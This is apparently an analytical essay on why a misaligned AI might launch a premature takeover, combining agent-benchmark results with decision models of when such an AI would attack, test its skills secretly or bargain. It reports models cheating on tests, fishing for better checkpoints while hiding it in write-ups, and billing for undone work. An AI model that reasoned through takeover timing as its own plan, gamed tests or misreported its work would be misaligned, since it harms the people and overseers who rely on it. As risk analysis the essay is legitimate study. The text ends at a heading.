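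In the newest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five real online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money over 77 hours, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 and no sales. A business called Same Day Funeral Programs made two sales and lost $503. Few human founders would make a profit in three days either, so the lack of customers is better evidence of the agents' limits than the losses are.

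An earlier test had similar results. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave seven agents $300 each and 72 hours, and none earned anything. One chose to sleep for more than 40 hours straight. Another billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done.

GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into over $15,000 in the simulation, but its successor couldn't find one real customer in three days. The two tests differ too much to compare directly. Still, making large profits with a simulated power company would give an AI only weak evidence that it could run a real one.

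### Research that goes nowhere

Research projects test whether an agent can tell that its plan is failing. Garikaparthi and colleagues took five papers that leading AI conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed each paper's new method from its code but left the data and the older methods. An agent built on GPT-5 then had 12 hours and $10 worth of computation to invent a method better than the older ones. It succeeded in 1 of 15 runs, where it also beat the withheld human method. On average, it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks.

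More time didn't help. Progress usually stopped after about nine hours, and when the researchers gave the best run on each problem another 12 hours and $10, the agent spent much of the extra budget on retries. The agent still fell short of the baselines when told the main idea of the human method, so it struggled mostly with carrying the idea out.

In one of these runs with a hint, the agent kept predicting success. It wrote that "Returns should improve substantially" when its scores were near zero. Later, it described its system as in a strong state with an average score of about 17, while the baseline scored 3,395. The component meant to generate training data had never produced any. The agent blamed poor results on its settings or too little training, and did not question its approach.

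Another agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, started a training job and watched its log file. The file stopped changing at 12:57 p.m. The agent looked at it at least six more times that evening and remarked that the timestamp was stuck, but decided that the computer was probably slow to write to the file, when in fact the training had crashed. An agent in a different run made the opposite mistake and canceled three jobs after 52 minutes because their logs were empty.

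In one case, an agent noticed duplicate programs on its computer and tried to clean up by shutting down every program written in Python, but it was running in Python too, so it also shut itself down. Starting afresh was a reasonable goal, but the agent did not first check what it depended on. An AI that removed its human workforce without realizing that it depended on their labor would be making the same mistake on a much larger scale.

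These agents are old by the standards of late 2026, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published, which the model had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% if we ignore how much its method slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

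Both models overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 privately described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out. This differs from honest overconfidence because the models had more accurate information about their failure than they reported, but it could similarly mislead an AI that relied on the reports. A large AI project would probably involve many agents, and an agent planning to replace human workers would have to rely on other agents' reports about power, mines and factories.

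In July 2026, researchers from several universities and the UK AI Security Institute tested agents with more time and money. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. The paper's human authors rejected both results. The agents had asked automated reviewers for criticism, and those reviewers raised some of the same objections as the human authors. The agents mostly continued in the same direction anyway and gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Neither agent spent even half of its budget, so they did not fail for lack of money.

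### The growth in task length

AI agents can complete far longer tasks than they could a few years ago. METR, an organization that measures the abilities of AI models, tests them on tasks that it has also given to skilled people. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes those people, at which the model succeeds 50% of the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 in 2022, 40 minutes for o1 in 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. On those figures, the horizon doubled every four to five months on average. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reported slower growth, with the horizon doubling every seven months for models released from 2019 to 2025.

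METR's more recent measurements are hard to interpret. Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, but only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the tests and extracted hidden solutions. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that its horizon was 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of these figures robust. Cheating would be less useful to an AI that had to keep itself running, because exploiting a bug in a test doesn't keep a power plant's turbine turning.

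A 50% success rate is far too low for keeping the power on. If an agent fails at a constant rate while it works, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

2^(−t/H),

where H is its time horizon. With a horizon of 16 hours, it would complete an 8-hour task 71% of the time and a 40-hour task 18% of the time. To succeed 99% of the time, it would have to stick to tasks of about 14 minutes. Actual failure rates are unlikely to be so constant, but the formula gives an idea of how far reliability lags behind the headline number.

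If the horizon keeps doubling, this would change quickly. At the recent pace, seven doublings would take it from 16 hours to over 2,000, roughly a person's working year, in less than three years. In November 2026, Anthropic described an even longer project. One of its engineers asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system, and the model coordinated over 1,000 copies of itself and other helpers for eight days, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The system starts up on a laptop and has working drivers, windows and an installer. This is strong evidence against the idea that AI agents inevitably lose track of long projects.

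Mistakes in an operating system are unusually easy to fix, though, because the agents could run their code at any moment and a faulty driver did no lasting damage. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that most tests of AI research also use tasks where success is easy to verify. Results are weaker on messier work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six leading models tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. Mining and chip making are messier still, and a mistake there can destroy a machine that takes months to replace.

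### Knowledge, memory and revision

Agents make at least three kinds of errors on long plans. If GPT-5.1 thought $2.40 was a fair wholesale price for a can of soda, it made an error of knowledge. A model that had the right price in its records but later misquotes it has made an error of memory. The agent with the frozen log file had all the information it needed but failed to revise its plan.

Errors of memory are probably shrinking fastest. No study has tracked the three kinds of error separately, so this judgment rests on indirect evidence, such as the best models' steady performance over a simulated year. Developers can also help a model remember without improving the model. Vending-Bench 2 provides tools for notes and reminders, and an AI could keep records of its supply chain in an ordinary database. Forgetting a supplier's name is therefore unlikely to make an advanced AI think it can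 operate without people.

Errors of knowledge are shrinking more unevenly. A web search can correct a wrong price but can't supply tacit knowledge. An agent can also know the right method but be unable to use it. Fable 5 fell short of the result in a human paper it was supposed to match, even when Epoch AI gave it the paper's text.

Failure to revise seems to be declining most slowly, except where a computer can quickly detect errors. It would probably also matter most for judging a supply chain, because any AI would start with gaps in its knowledge. An AI that revised well could run a power plant with robots, see which jobs still needed people, and lower its estimate of what it could do alone. If the plant stopped because a contractor hadn't come, an AI that revised badly might improve the schedule and still underestimate its dependence on the contractor.

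But even an AI that revised its plans perfectly would need evidence of problems, and it might have none if people, like the contractors at the solar farm, were quietly fixing them.

An AI can also give up too early on a plan that would have worked. In Epoch AI's test, Fable 5.1 began to rebuild the method from the human paper, which it had probably seen in training, but abandoned it after several bad results. An AI that dropped robot projects this readily might depend on people for longer than it had to. A stubborn AI could be equally harmless if it had decided early on that it needed people, since it might keep believing this long after robots had removed the need.

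## How a wrong estimate becomes a premature act

A misaligned AI could overestimate its ability to survive without people and still do no harm for years. It would act on that belief only if it also thought that it could defeat the people who resisted and that it would gain more by acting now than by waiting.

Let W be the AI's chance of defeating human opposition. Let S, which earlier stood for a length of time, now stand for the chance that time to self-sufficiency is shorter than unattended operating time, so that the AI outlasts the loss of its workers. Its chance of lasting success is W × S. Count lasting success as 1 and every kind of failure as 0, and let V be the value of waiting on the same scale. An AI that maximizes expected value acts if

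estimated W × estimated S > V.

Nobody knows the real values, so the numbers in these examples are illustrative. Suppose W is 0.6 and waiting is worth 0.25. Acting makes sense only if S is above 0.25 / 0.6, or about 0.42. An AI that believes S is 0.7 calculates a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of lasting success, which is better than the 0.25 from waiting, so it acts. If S is really 0.05, its true chance is 3%.

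| Outcome | What the AI expects | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| People defeat the AI | 40% | 40% |
| The AI wins and keeps running | 42% | 3% |
| The AI wins and then breaks down | 18% | 57% |

This AI's only mistake is about what happens after the fight. It gives up an option worth 0.25 for a gamble worth 0.03, and it will most likely win and then stop running.

To make that mistake, the AI has to overestimate S by at least 37 percentage points, about as large an error as some models made about their own programming. Smaller errors are enough if the AI also overestimates W. With W at 0.5 and S at 0.4, the true chance is 20% and the AI should wait. If it overestimates each by 10 points, it estimates a 30% chance and acts.

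The error can also lead the AI to a deadlier plan. Suppose it could try to seize power while keeping its workforce alive. This is harder, so W is only 0.3, but the AI would have an 80% chance of keeping itself running, which gives a 24% chance overall. With accurate estimates, it would much prefer this plan to the one that kills its workers, which has a 3% chance, but would narrowly prefer to wait. If it believes that robots can replace its workers, however, the plan that kills them looks better, at 42%.

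An AI could also leave S out. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith notes that a planner may fail to consider an option it would have chosen. An AI could overlook a requirement in the same way. If it never thought about maintenance, it would in effect set S to 1 and act because 60% is more than 25%.

### What the AI could lose by waiting

If robots are improving, an AI that waits should have a better chance later. But waiting is worth little to it if it no longer exists by then, or no longer has the same goals.

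Retraining is one threat to a misaligned AI's goals, because developers keep adjusting their models and an adjustment could change an AI's goals along with its skills. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) compares this to a bargain in which an altruist stacks bricks in the desert for a million years and then receives billions of dollars to give away. Meanwhile, a machine adjusts his brain to make him stack better. He may end up loving well-stacked bricks and caring much less about charity. An AI that behaves well in training to protect its goals might lose them in the same way.

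Some researchers expect an AI's goals to stop changing once it behaves well for strategic reasons, because its behavior already earns the highest reward. Carlsmith is unsure, and credits the researcher Katja Grace with a good counterargument. If an AI would behave equally well in training whether it secretly wanted paperclips or staples, training doesn't push it to keep wanting paperclips. The AI might not mind a small change, but it would have to guess how large the change would be.

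A company may also replace the model. Carlsmith describes an AI that can't escape its developer, though a model two generations later will be able to. Waiting helps the first AI only if the later one shares its goals or rewards it for its help. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, which discusses AIs that hide their misalignment, says an early AI probably couldn't count on either. The two can't negotiate in advance because the later model doesn't exist yet. The early AI could try to shape the later model's goals, but it would have to work secretly, and its developers, with far more freedom, had already failed to give the early AI the goals they intended.

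Rival AI systems are also a threat, because one of them may take power first. Even if many AIs rebelled together, a model from a second-tier company might get only a small share of the power, or none. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* suggests that such competition could push an AI to act before it has had time to learn to judge its own abilities well. Rivals would then make the AI more likely to act on a wrong estimate before correcting it.

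### Acting early without a mistake

Suppose an AI has a 3% chance of lasting success today, and this would grow steadily to 90% over ten years, or by about 41% a year. Let r be the yearly risk that retraining, replacement or a rival ends its chances. Waiting another year multiplies its prospects by

1.41 × (1 − r),

which is more than 1 only if r is below about 29%. The table compares this AI with one in the same position that wrongly believes it has a 42% chance today. Both expect 90% in ten years.

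| Yearly risk | Value of waiting ten years | AI that knows its chance is 3% | AI that believes its chance is 42% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.54 | waits | waits |
| 10% | 0.31 | waits | acts |
| 20% | 0.10 | waits | acts |
| 30% | 0.025 | acts | acts |
| 50% | 0.001 | acts | acts |

At a yearly risk of 30% or more, the AI acts even if all its estimates are correct. It expects to fail, but it expects waiting to be worse.

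The formula doesn't include the AI's current odds of success. An AI with a one-in-a-million chance would have as much reason to act at once as an AI with a 10% chance, if its chance were growing more slowly than the risk was reducing it. A weak AI with poor prospects might therefore attack sooner than a strong one. This holds only if the AI has nothing else to lose, which is a strong assumption.

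The value of waiting can also drop suddenly. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a fictional scenario that revises an earlier one in which a company learns that its most capable model, Agent-4, is misaligned and shuts it down. The revision starts from the idea that such a model might not "go down without a fight." Once a shutdown is certain, V is close to zero, and even a 3% chance looks worth taking.

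The test for telling haste from error is whether the AI would still have acted if it had known the true value of S. In the table, accurate information would stop the attempt at 10% and 20% but not at 30%. Investigators couldn't rerun a real attempt, but they could look for the AI's estimates in its notes and reasoning, if it had recorded them honestly. Timing might also help, since a hasty AI would probably act shortly before a planned retraining or shutdown, while a mistaken one might act after news that made robots look more capable than they were.

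An attempt can also require both haste and error. At a yearly risk of 10%, the AI makes the attempt only if it is mistaken. With no risk, waiting would be worth 0.9, and even the mistaken AI would hold back.

One respondent to *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* thinks an AI is more likely to knowingly take a bad gamble than to badly misjudge its odds. The respondent expects AIs to differ more in how much they stand to gain or lose if others take over than in their estimates. That seems plausible for W, but less so for S, because even Cotra and Lee disagree about S by decades. If the respondent is right, better information about power plants and fabs would prevent fewer attempts than one might hope, because a hasty AI may already have it.

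### Satisfaction, ambition and fear of failure

The rule so far treats all failures as equally bad and ignores what the AI has to do to succeed. Carlsmith's framework adds these considerations. It lists five things that decide whether a takeover attempt is rational for an AI:

- how satisfied it is with its best peaceful option
- how much it wants the world it would control after winning, which Carlsmith calls ambition
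- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing, which he calls inhibition
- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes the outcomes in which it tries and fails

In a February 2025 version, Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with it, but would then have to move abroad under a new name. Her choice depends on how much she likes her job, what the money would be worth to her in hiding, how she feels about lying and stealing, and how much she fears the police.

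Let p be the AI's estimate of W × S, G the value it places on success after allowing for its inhibitions, and L the value it places on failure. It acts if

p × G + (1 − p) × L > V.

The simple rule is the case where G is 1 and L is 0. If failure is as bad as success is good, so that L is −1, and V is still 0.25, the AI needs p to be above 0.625 to act. An AI that believes it has a 42% chance of success would wait. With W at 0.6, p can't exceed 0.6, so the AI would wait even if it were certain it could live without people. Strong inhibitions also raise the threshold. If they cut G to 0.5 while L stays at 0, the AI needs p to be above 0.5.

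Fear of failure therefore protects well against an honest mistake, but not if the AI fears retraining just as much. If waiting and failing are both worth −1, the AI loses nothing by trying and will act on any chance of success, however small.

An AI's level of ambition matters most when its odds of a successful takeover are poor. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that could either make a dozen paperclips today, before people caught and modified it, or keep pretending to be aligned for a tiny chance at 10⁷⁰ paperclips after a takeover. If it values every paperclip equally, it will choose the tiny chance. If it mainly wants to make at least one, it will make its dozen now and let people modify it. An AI with poor odds may therefore commit a small, harmless act of disobedience instead of attacking.

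Carlsmith also points out that an AI has to judge the takeover actually available to it. Someone might like to rule a flourishing kingdom, but not if the only way to take it is to destroy it with nuclear weapons. An AI that relies on human labor would face a similar problem if it attacked with a deadly pathogen, because it would kill the workers who made the world useful to it. An AI that saw this would be less tempted to attack. But if it believed that robots could do the work, it might not count the workers' deaths as damage to what it was trying to win.

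Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI takeover relies heavily on the assumption that an AI could win very easily. W is then close to 1, and the AI can largely ignore its fear of failure. But an AI that wins easily may not survive afterward. With S at 0.05, an AI certain to win would have only a 5% chance of lasting success. A smaller overestimate of S would also be enough to make it act. With V at 0.25, it would act if it believed S was above 0.25, while the AI with W at 0.6 had to believe S was above 0.42.

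### Bargaining instead

An AI that is weaker than the rest of the world combined may have much better options than a doomed attack, such as trading, asking for legal rights, or trying to persuade people to share its aims. These peaceful options raise V in the rule. A reader commenting on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* suggests that an AI that wanted paperclips could win the right to own its labor, sell its services, and buy an enormous number of paperclips. War is wasteful by comparison, and other AIs with something to lose would join the defense.

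In an essay on such a bargain, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, imagines CoCo-Q, a misaligned AI in 2028 that wants to seize power but knows it can't. It quietly sabotages safety research instead, and its more capable successor takes over. Redwood Research proposes offering an AI like CoCo-Q a deal in which it would reveal its misalignment and stop the sabotage, and in return the company would donate to a foundation that pursues the AI's interests. The essay focuses on AIs with at most about a 1% chance of gaining significant control of the future, which should find the offer attractive because they expect better models to replace them soon.

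Poor prospects could push an AI into a hasty attack, but they also make it more willing to make a deal, if anyone offers one it trusts. AIs currently can't own property or sign contracts. In Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, the law professor Peter Salib says of an agent without power, "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

An overconfident AI is much harder to satisfy. If it believes it has a 42% chance of lasting success, it will refuse an offer worth 0.3 on a scale where success is worth 1, even though its true chance is 3%. If it also thinks there is only a 50% chance that people will keep their word, the offer must be worth at least 0.84. Redwood Research considers credible promises the central difficulty, and its researcher Alexa Pan told Transformer that developers have a strong incentive to trick AIs into revealing misalignment.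 *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests favoring deals that both sides can verifiably complete soon, which would avoid some of this problem.

There is a little evidence that AIs respond to offers. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and Kyle Fish of Anthropic gave Claude 3 Opus a chance to object to tasks it didn't want to do, with a donation of up to $4,000 to causes of its choice. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers paid. But offering money changed its behavior no more than offering to let it raise its objections with Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare. The experiment is weak evidence of how an AI that believes it could win a war would respond to an offer, because Claude wasn't being asked to give up a chance to take over.

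The case for bargaining is therefore strongest for AIs that know they are weak. It gives good reason to expect that trustworthy offers from people would reduce hasty attacks, but little reason to expect that they would reduce attacks based on a wrong estimate.

### How a capable AI could still be wrong

An AI with even a 5% chance of permanently defeating humanity would have to be very good at planning and understanding the world, so one might reasonably expect it to be fairly rational in general and to notice that it needs people.

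This is probably right about many kinds of mistake, but practice at hacking or persuasion, which raises W, would do little to improve an AI's estimate of S. *Will an overconfident AGI mistakenly expect to conquer the world?* expects early AGIs to be better than the US government or Google at tasks with plenty of feedback, such as influencing public opinion. It expects them to be weaker at tasks that depend on hard-to-test ideas about cause and effect, such as fighting wars. It compares such an AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources.

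An AI without direct evidence may fall back on what it has read. The same post suggests that one or two AGIs might be swayed by Yudkowsky's claims that a superintelligence could easily build advanced nanotechnology, tiny machines that assemble things molecule by molecule. Even if the rest of its reasoning were sound, an AI that believed this about itself could conclude that it didn't need human-run mines or fabs, and put S close to 1.

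*The Leeroy Jenkins principle* answers the objection with examples of highly intelligent people who behaved foolishly, and argues that at least some AGIs will have similar faults. The comparison is only suggestive, since developers can test and retrain an AI far more thoroughly than they could a person. But developers would have little reason to train an AI to judge whether it could survive their deaths.

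A rational AI might at least recognize that its estimate of S was uncertain. It would then naturally test the skills it was unsure of.

### Testing the skills first

An AI could practice untested skills before relying on them, but AI Impacts argues that people would notice this much more easily than deception, because they can see whether an AI is making semiconductors or maintaining a power grid. On this view, a careful AI would either hold back or alert people by practicing.

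Whether the AI runs the test depends on how much it expects to learn. Return to the AI with W at 0.6, V at 0.25 and a belief that S is 0.7, and suppose a test could settle for certain whether it would survive. It expects to pass with probability 0.7. If it passes, it attacks, and if it fails, it waits. Testing first is therefore worth

0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.495,

compared with 0.42 for attacking at once. But if people notice the test and stop the AI for good, it loses everything. It will therefore skip the test if it thinks the chance of this is above about 15%. Running a chip plant for months in secret would surely be riskier than that.

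A more confident AI has even less reason to test. If it believes S is 0.95, it will skip the test whenever the risk of discovery is above about 2%. So the more overconfident an AI is, the less likely it is to check whether it is wrong. AI Impacts is right that skipping the test is reckless, but an overconfident AI wouldn't see it that way.

An AI might not need to hide its tests, though. If companies hand more of the supply chain to AI because it is profitable, as Cotra expects, the AI could learn to run power plants and factories as part of ordinary business. Nobody would find this suspicious, and a failed trial would do the AI little harm. But it could still overlook the people helping it, as in the solar farm example.

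People might even ask for the test. AI Impacts mentions that they could ask an AI to show that it can recreate itself, for example by designing von Neumann probes (spacecraft that build copies of themselves), and calls this "an obviously dangerous request." The AI would learn from the result whether it still needed people, and if it failed, people would also learn that it did.

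## Why the most optimistic estimate is the one acted on

The AIs in the previous examples acted too early because each held one badly mistaken belief. An AI whose estimates were right on average could also act too early, because the plan that looked best out of many would probably be one whose chances of success it had overestimated. Similarly, if many misaligned AIs were waiting to act, the first to move would probably be one that had underestimated how long it needed to wait.

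### Picking the best of 20 plans

Suppose an AI considers 20 takeover plans, each with a true 10% chance of lasting success. Its estimates are correct on average, but each contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall within 15 points of the true chance. The AI picks the plan with the highest estimate.

Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, show that the largest of n draws from a normal distribution lies on average about

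(0.2069 × ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴

standard deviations above the mean. For 20 plans this comes to 1.87, so the best-looking plan appears to have a chance of about 10 + 1.87 × 15 = 38%. Its real chance is still 10%. (Errors this large would push some estimates below zero, which is impossible for a probability, but only the highest estimates matter here.)

If waiting is worth 25%, as in the earlier examples, the AI should reject all 20 plans. Each estimate has a 16% chance of exceeding 25% by luck, so the chance that at least one of the 20 does is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. The AI would correctly reject a single plan 84% of the time, but with 20 to choose from, it will almost certainly go ahead with one.

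Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They calculated that when options are equally good, the best-looking one appears better than it is by an average of 0.56 standard deviations if there are two options, 0.85 if there are three and 1.54 if there are ten. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the best-looking option is never underestimated on average. If plan A looks best and plan B is truly best, then A's estimate is at least as high as B's and A's true value is at most as high as B's, so A's overestimate is at least as large as B's. Since the AI's estimate of B is right on average, its estimate of A is on average either right or too high.

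The effect shrinks when one option is clearly better than the rest, because the AI will then usually pick that option anyway. With three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average overestimate falls from 0.85 to 0.54 standard deviations. Smith and Winkler originally gave the second figure as 0.22, but in a correction (2007) they reported a mistake in their simulation and concluded that the effect is substantially larger.

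An AI is also more likely to pick a plan it knows little about. Suppose that ten of the 20 plans keep the human workforce and ten replace it with robots. All have the same true chance of success, but the AI's errors in estimating that chance have a standard deviation of 5 points for the worker plans and 15 points for the robot plans, since it has never tried to run an economy with robots alone. If the errors are independent, a robot plan will look best more than nine times in ten. The AI would then usually choose one of these deadlier plans because it understands them less well.

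In practice the errors would be correlated, because every robot plan depends on the same guesses about robots. Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect of correlation with two equally good options, where each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time. If they are identical, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen estimate is right on average. If half the variance in the errors on the 20 plans were shared, the average overestimate would fall from 28 points to about 20. But if the shared guesses about robots were too optimistic, every robot plan would look too good, and comparing the plans wouldn't reveal the mistake.

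### Correcting for luck

An AI could correct for the optimizer's curse by distrusting high estimates in proportion to how noisy they are. Suppose it knew that such plans' true chances of success averaged 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. Only a tenth of the variance in its estimates would then reflect real differences between plans, since 5² / (5² + 15²) = 0.1. An estimate of 38% is 28 points above the average, and the AI should count only a tenth of that difference. This gives a corrected estimate of roughly 13%, well below the 25% it could get by waiting. Smith and Winkler proved that this kind of correction removes the curse, but Ben-Haim asks where the decision maker would get the necessary probabilities. An AI planning for a world without people would have no record of earlier plans to get them from.

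A capable AI would certainly have read about the optimizer's curse, but it might not guard against it. In *Explore or Confirm?* (2026), five models had a limited number of noisy measurements with which to find good candidates, such as useful proteins. In 78% of its attempts in one setting, Gemini 3.1 Pro's final choice was a candidate it had measured only once. Neither long reasoning nor changes to the instructions prevented this. Three of the other models repeated measurements so often that they were seldom misled by a lucky result, but they found few good candidates. So the curse doesn't affect all AIs equally, and an AI can easily correct for it when it can measure its favorite option again, which it can't do with a plan that kills its workers.

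The same effect could distort an AI's view of its own abilities. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes systems that test changes to themselves and keep those that score well. Suppose a change makes the system worse by e, and the test has random errors with a standard deviation of e. The system keeps the change only if the test shows an improvement. In those cases, the measured effect is too high by 1.53e on average, so the system appears to have improved by about half of e when it has actually got worse by e. An AI that added up such results would become more confident in its abilities even though they hadn't improved.

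### The first of many to act

A group of careful agents can make the same error as one agent with many plans. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine that any of 20 countries could cool the Earth by releasing sulfate particles into the air. Nineteen decide that it would do more harm than good. One disagrees and does it anyway, and the whole planet cools. If each of N agents has an independent chance p of wrongly approving a harmful action, the chance that somebody takes it is

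1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 16%, four agents are enough to bring this to about 50%, by the same arithmetic as for the 20 plans. Bostrom and colleagues call this effect the *unilateralist's curse* and compare it to an auction in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value.

Bostrom and colleagues describe the unilateralist's curse among agents that all want what is best for everyone. Misaligned AIs would not want that, but the curse could still affect them, because it requires only that one agent can act alone and that the others can't stop it. They also discuss agents that can spoil a plan by themselves. An AI that attacked too early could spoil the plans of every AI still waiting, by alerting people to the danger.

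Rational agents can correct for this without talking to each other. Each one asks what the evidence would suggest if its own estimate were the most optimistic in the group. In one of the paper's examples, a lone agent should act whenever its estimate is above zero, but an agent in a group of four should act only if its estimate is above 1, which is one standard deviation of the error. A misaligned AI could similarly wonder why no other AI had attacked yet and conclude that it was probably overconfident. But it would have to guess how many other misaligned AIs there were, because they would be hiding. It might also hurry for fear that one of them would act first.

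Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone against the group's judgment. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* disputes this advice and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record doesn't support it. People who defied a consensus have sometimes been right, which is a good reason to tolerate dissent among people, but it doesn't change the arithmetic that makes the most optimistic estimate the one acted on.

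### A thousand plotting AIs

In 2024, the blogger titotal applied similar reasoning to AI takeover in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*. The title comes from a video of an online game in which a player charges at the monsters while his team is still planning, and gets them all killed. In the model, 1,000 misaligned AIs are secretly preparing to attack. Each guesses how many years of preparation it needs for a good chance of victory, say 80%, and attacks when that time is up. The right answer is 10 years, and the guesses average 10 years with a standard deviation of 2.

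Most of the AIs guess roughly right, but the lowest guess determines when the first attack comes. When titotal ran the simulation many times, the first attack came most often at about 3.8 years and never close to 10. The table also gives averages, calculated with the formula for the largest of n draws, which works equally well for the smallest.

| Number of AIs | Most common time of first attack, from titotal | Average time of first attack | Chance that nobody attacks early |
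|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.8 years | 3.5 years | almost zero |
| 10 | 7.5 years | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | – | 8.3 years | 12.5% |

With three AIs, titotal judges that the first attack has a decent chance of coming on time and an equally good chance of coming at least four years early. A direct calculation puts the chance of an attack that early a little lower, at about 7%. Either way, an AI that is right on average is quite likely to find that a competitor has acted too soon.

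In a second version, companies release the AIs one after another over five years. Later AIs are more capable, so the preparation they need falls from 10 years to 1, and the standard deviation of their guesses falls from 3 years to 1. Over 10,000 runs, the median first attack came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature. The most capable AIs had not been released by then, so their more accurate guesses could not affect the outcome.

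Titotal also found a case in which the AIs win. In it, AIs are released over 50 years, while the preparation needed falls from 100 years to 1 and the standard deviation of their estimates falls from 10 years to a tenth of a year. The last AIs can attack at about year 51. One of the first AIs would have to underestimate its 100 years by almost five standard deviations to attack before them, so the accurate AIs attack first. When titotal cut the starting figure from 100 years to 70, an error of about two standard deviations was enough, and the first attack was premature again. A takeover that looked hopeless to early AIs would therefore give people less warning than one that looked merely difficult. Titotal considers such a long wait unlikely and adds that it would at least give people more time to discover the plots.

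As titotal stresses, the model's numbers are only illustrative. A standard deviation of 2 years is surely too small for estimates of how soon an AI could live without people, since Cotra and Lee differ by decades. If one standard deviation were a factor of two instead, the lowest of ten guesses would typically be about 3.4 years, and the lowest of 1,000 about one year.

An early attack in the model could still succeed. An AI that needs 10 years to reach an 80% chance of success might have a 70% chance after nine. The model shows that the first attack would probably come before the AI was ready, but not how likely that attack would be to fail.

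### How many separate guesses there are

The statistical model assumes that the AIs' errors are independent. But a company may run millions of copies of one AI model, all with the same training. Even models from different companies often agree when they are wrong, like the three that made the same prediction on 87% of coding tasks and were mostly wrong. Suppose shared errors account for 90% of the variance in the guesses of 1,000 AIs. The first attack would then come at about 8 years on average instead of 3.5, slightly earlier than with three independent AIs.

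Copies of a model wouldn't agree perfectly, because a model's confidence can change a great deal depending on its recent inputs. But the number of independent guesses is probably much closer to the number of different models than to the number of running copies. Titotal counts separate versions as different AIs and still expects more than three of them.

Shared errors make a lone early attacker less likely, but they could also make a premature attack much larger. If a model underestimated how long it would need human workers, thousands of its copies might act on that mistake at about the same time. They would be harder to defeat than one AI acting alone, and if they won, they would all discover that they still needed those workers.

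The number of AIs that want to take over may also be small. If 1% of 1,000 AIs wanted to, the model would have only ten attackers, and if training removed the desire, it would have none. Titotal accepts this and concludes that the number of early attacks depends directly on how common such AIs are.

Alternatively, misaligned AIs might allow for their own errors and demand near-certainty before they act. If each one waits five years longer than it thinks necessary, the average first attack among ten AIs moves from 6.9 years to 11.9, which is late enough. Among 1,000 AIs, it moves from 3.5 to 8.5, which is still too early. Titotal asks why every AI would be so careful when a very ambitious one might attack at almost any odds.

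*Can the AI afford to wait?* argues that the weakest AI capable of a takeover might be below human level at many mental tasks and far above it at others. Commenters on the post disagree about whether an AI able to win would still be reckless. One thinks an AI with a real chance of success would reason quite well. Another expects at least some variation, with some systems breaking out early and others waiting too long, whether or not it made sense for them. This variation matters more here than how a typical system would behave, because a single exception is enough for an early attack.

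The argument would not apply if AI ability jumped suddenly. *Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?* expects AIs near human level to try destructive things and fail, unless development goes very quickly from 25% of human ability to 300%. In that case, there might never be an AI dangerous enough to attack but weak enough to lose. Titotal thinks such a jump is extremely unlikely, and adds that weaker AIs could still attack before it.

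### Whether failed attacks would warn people

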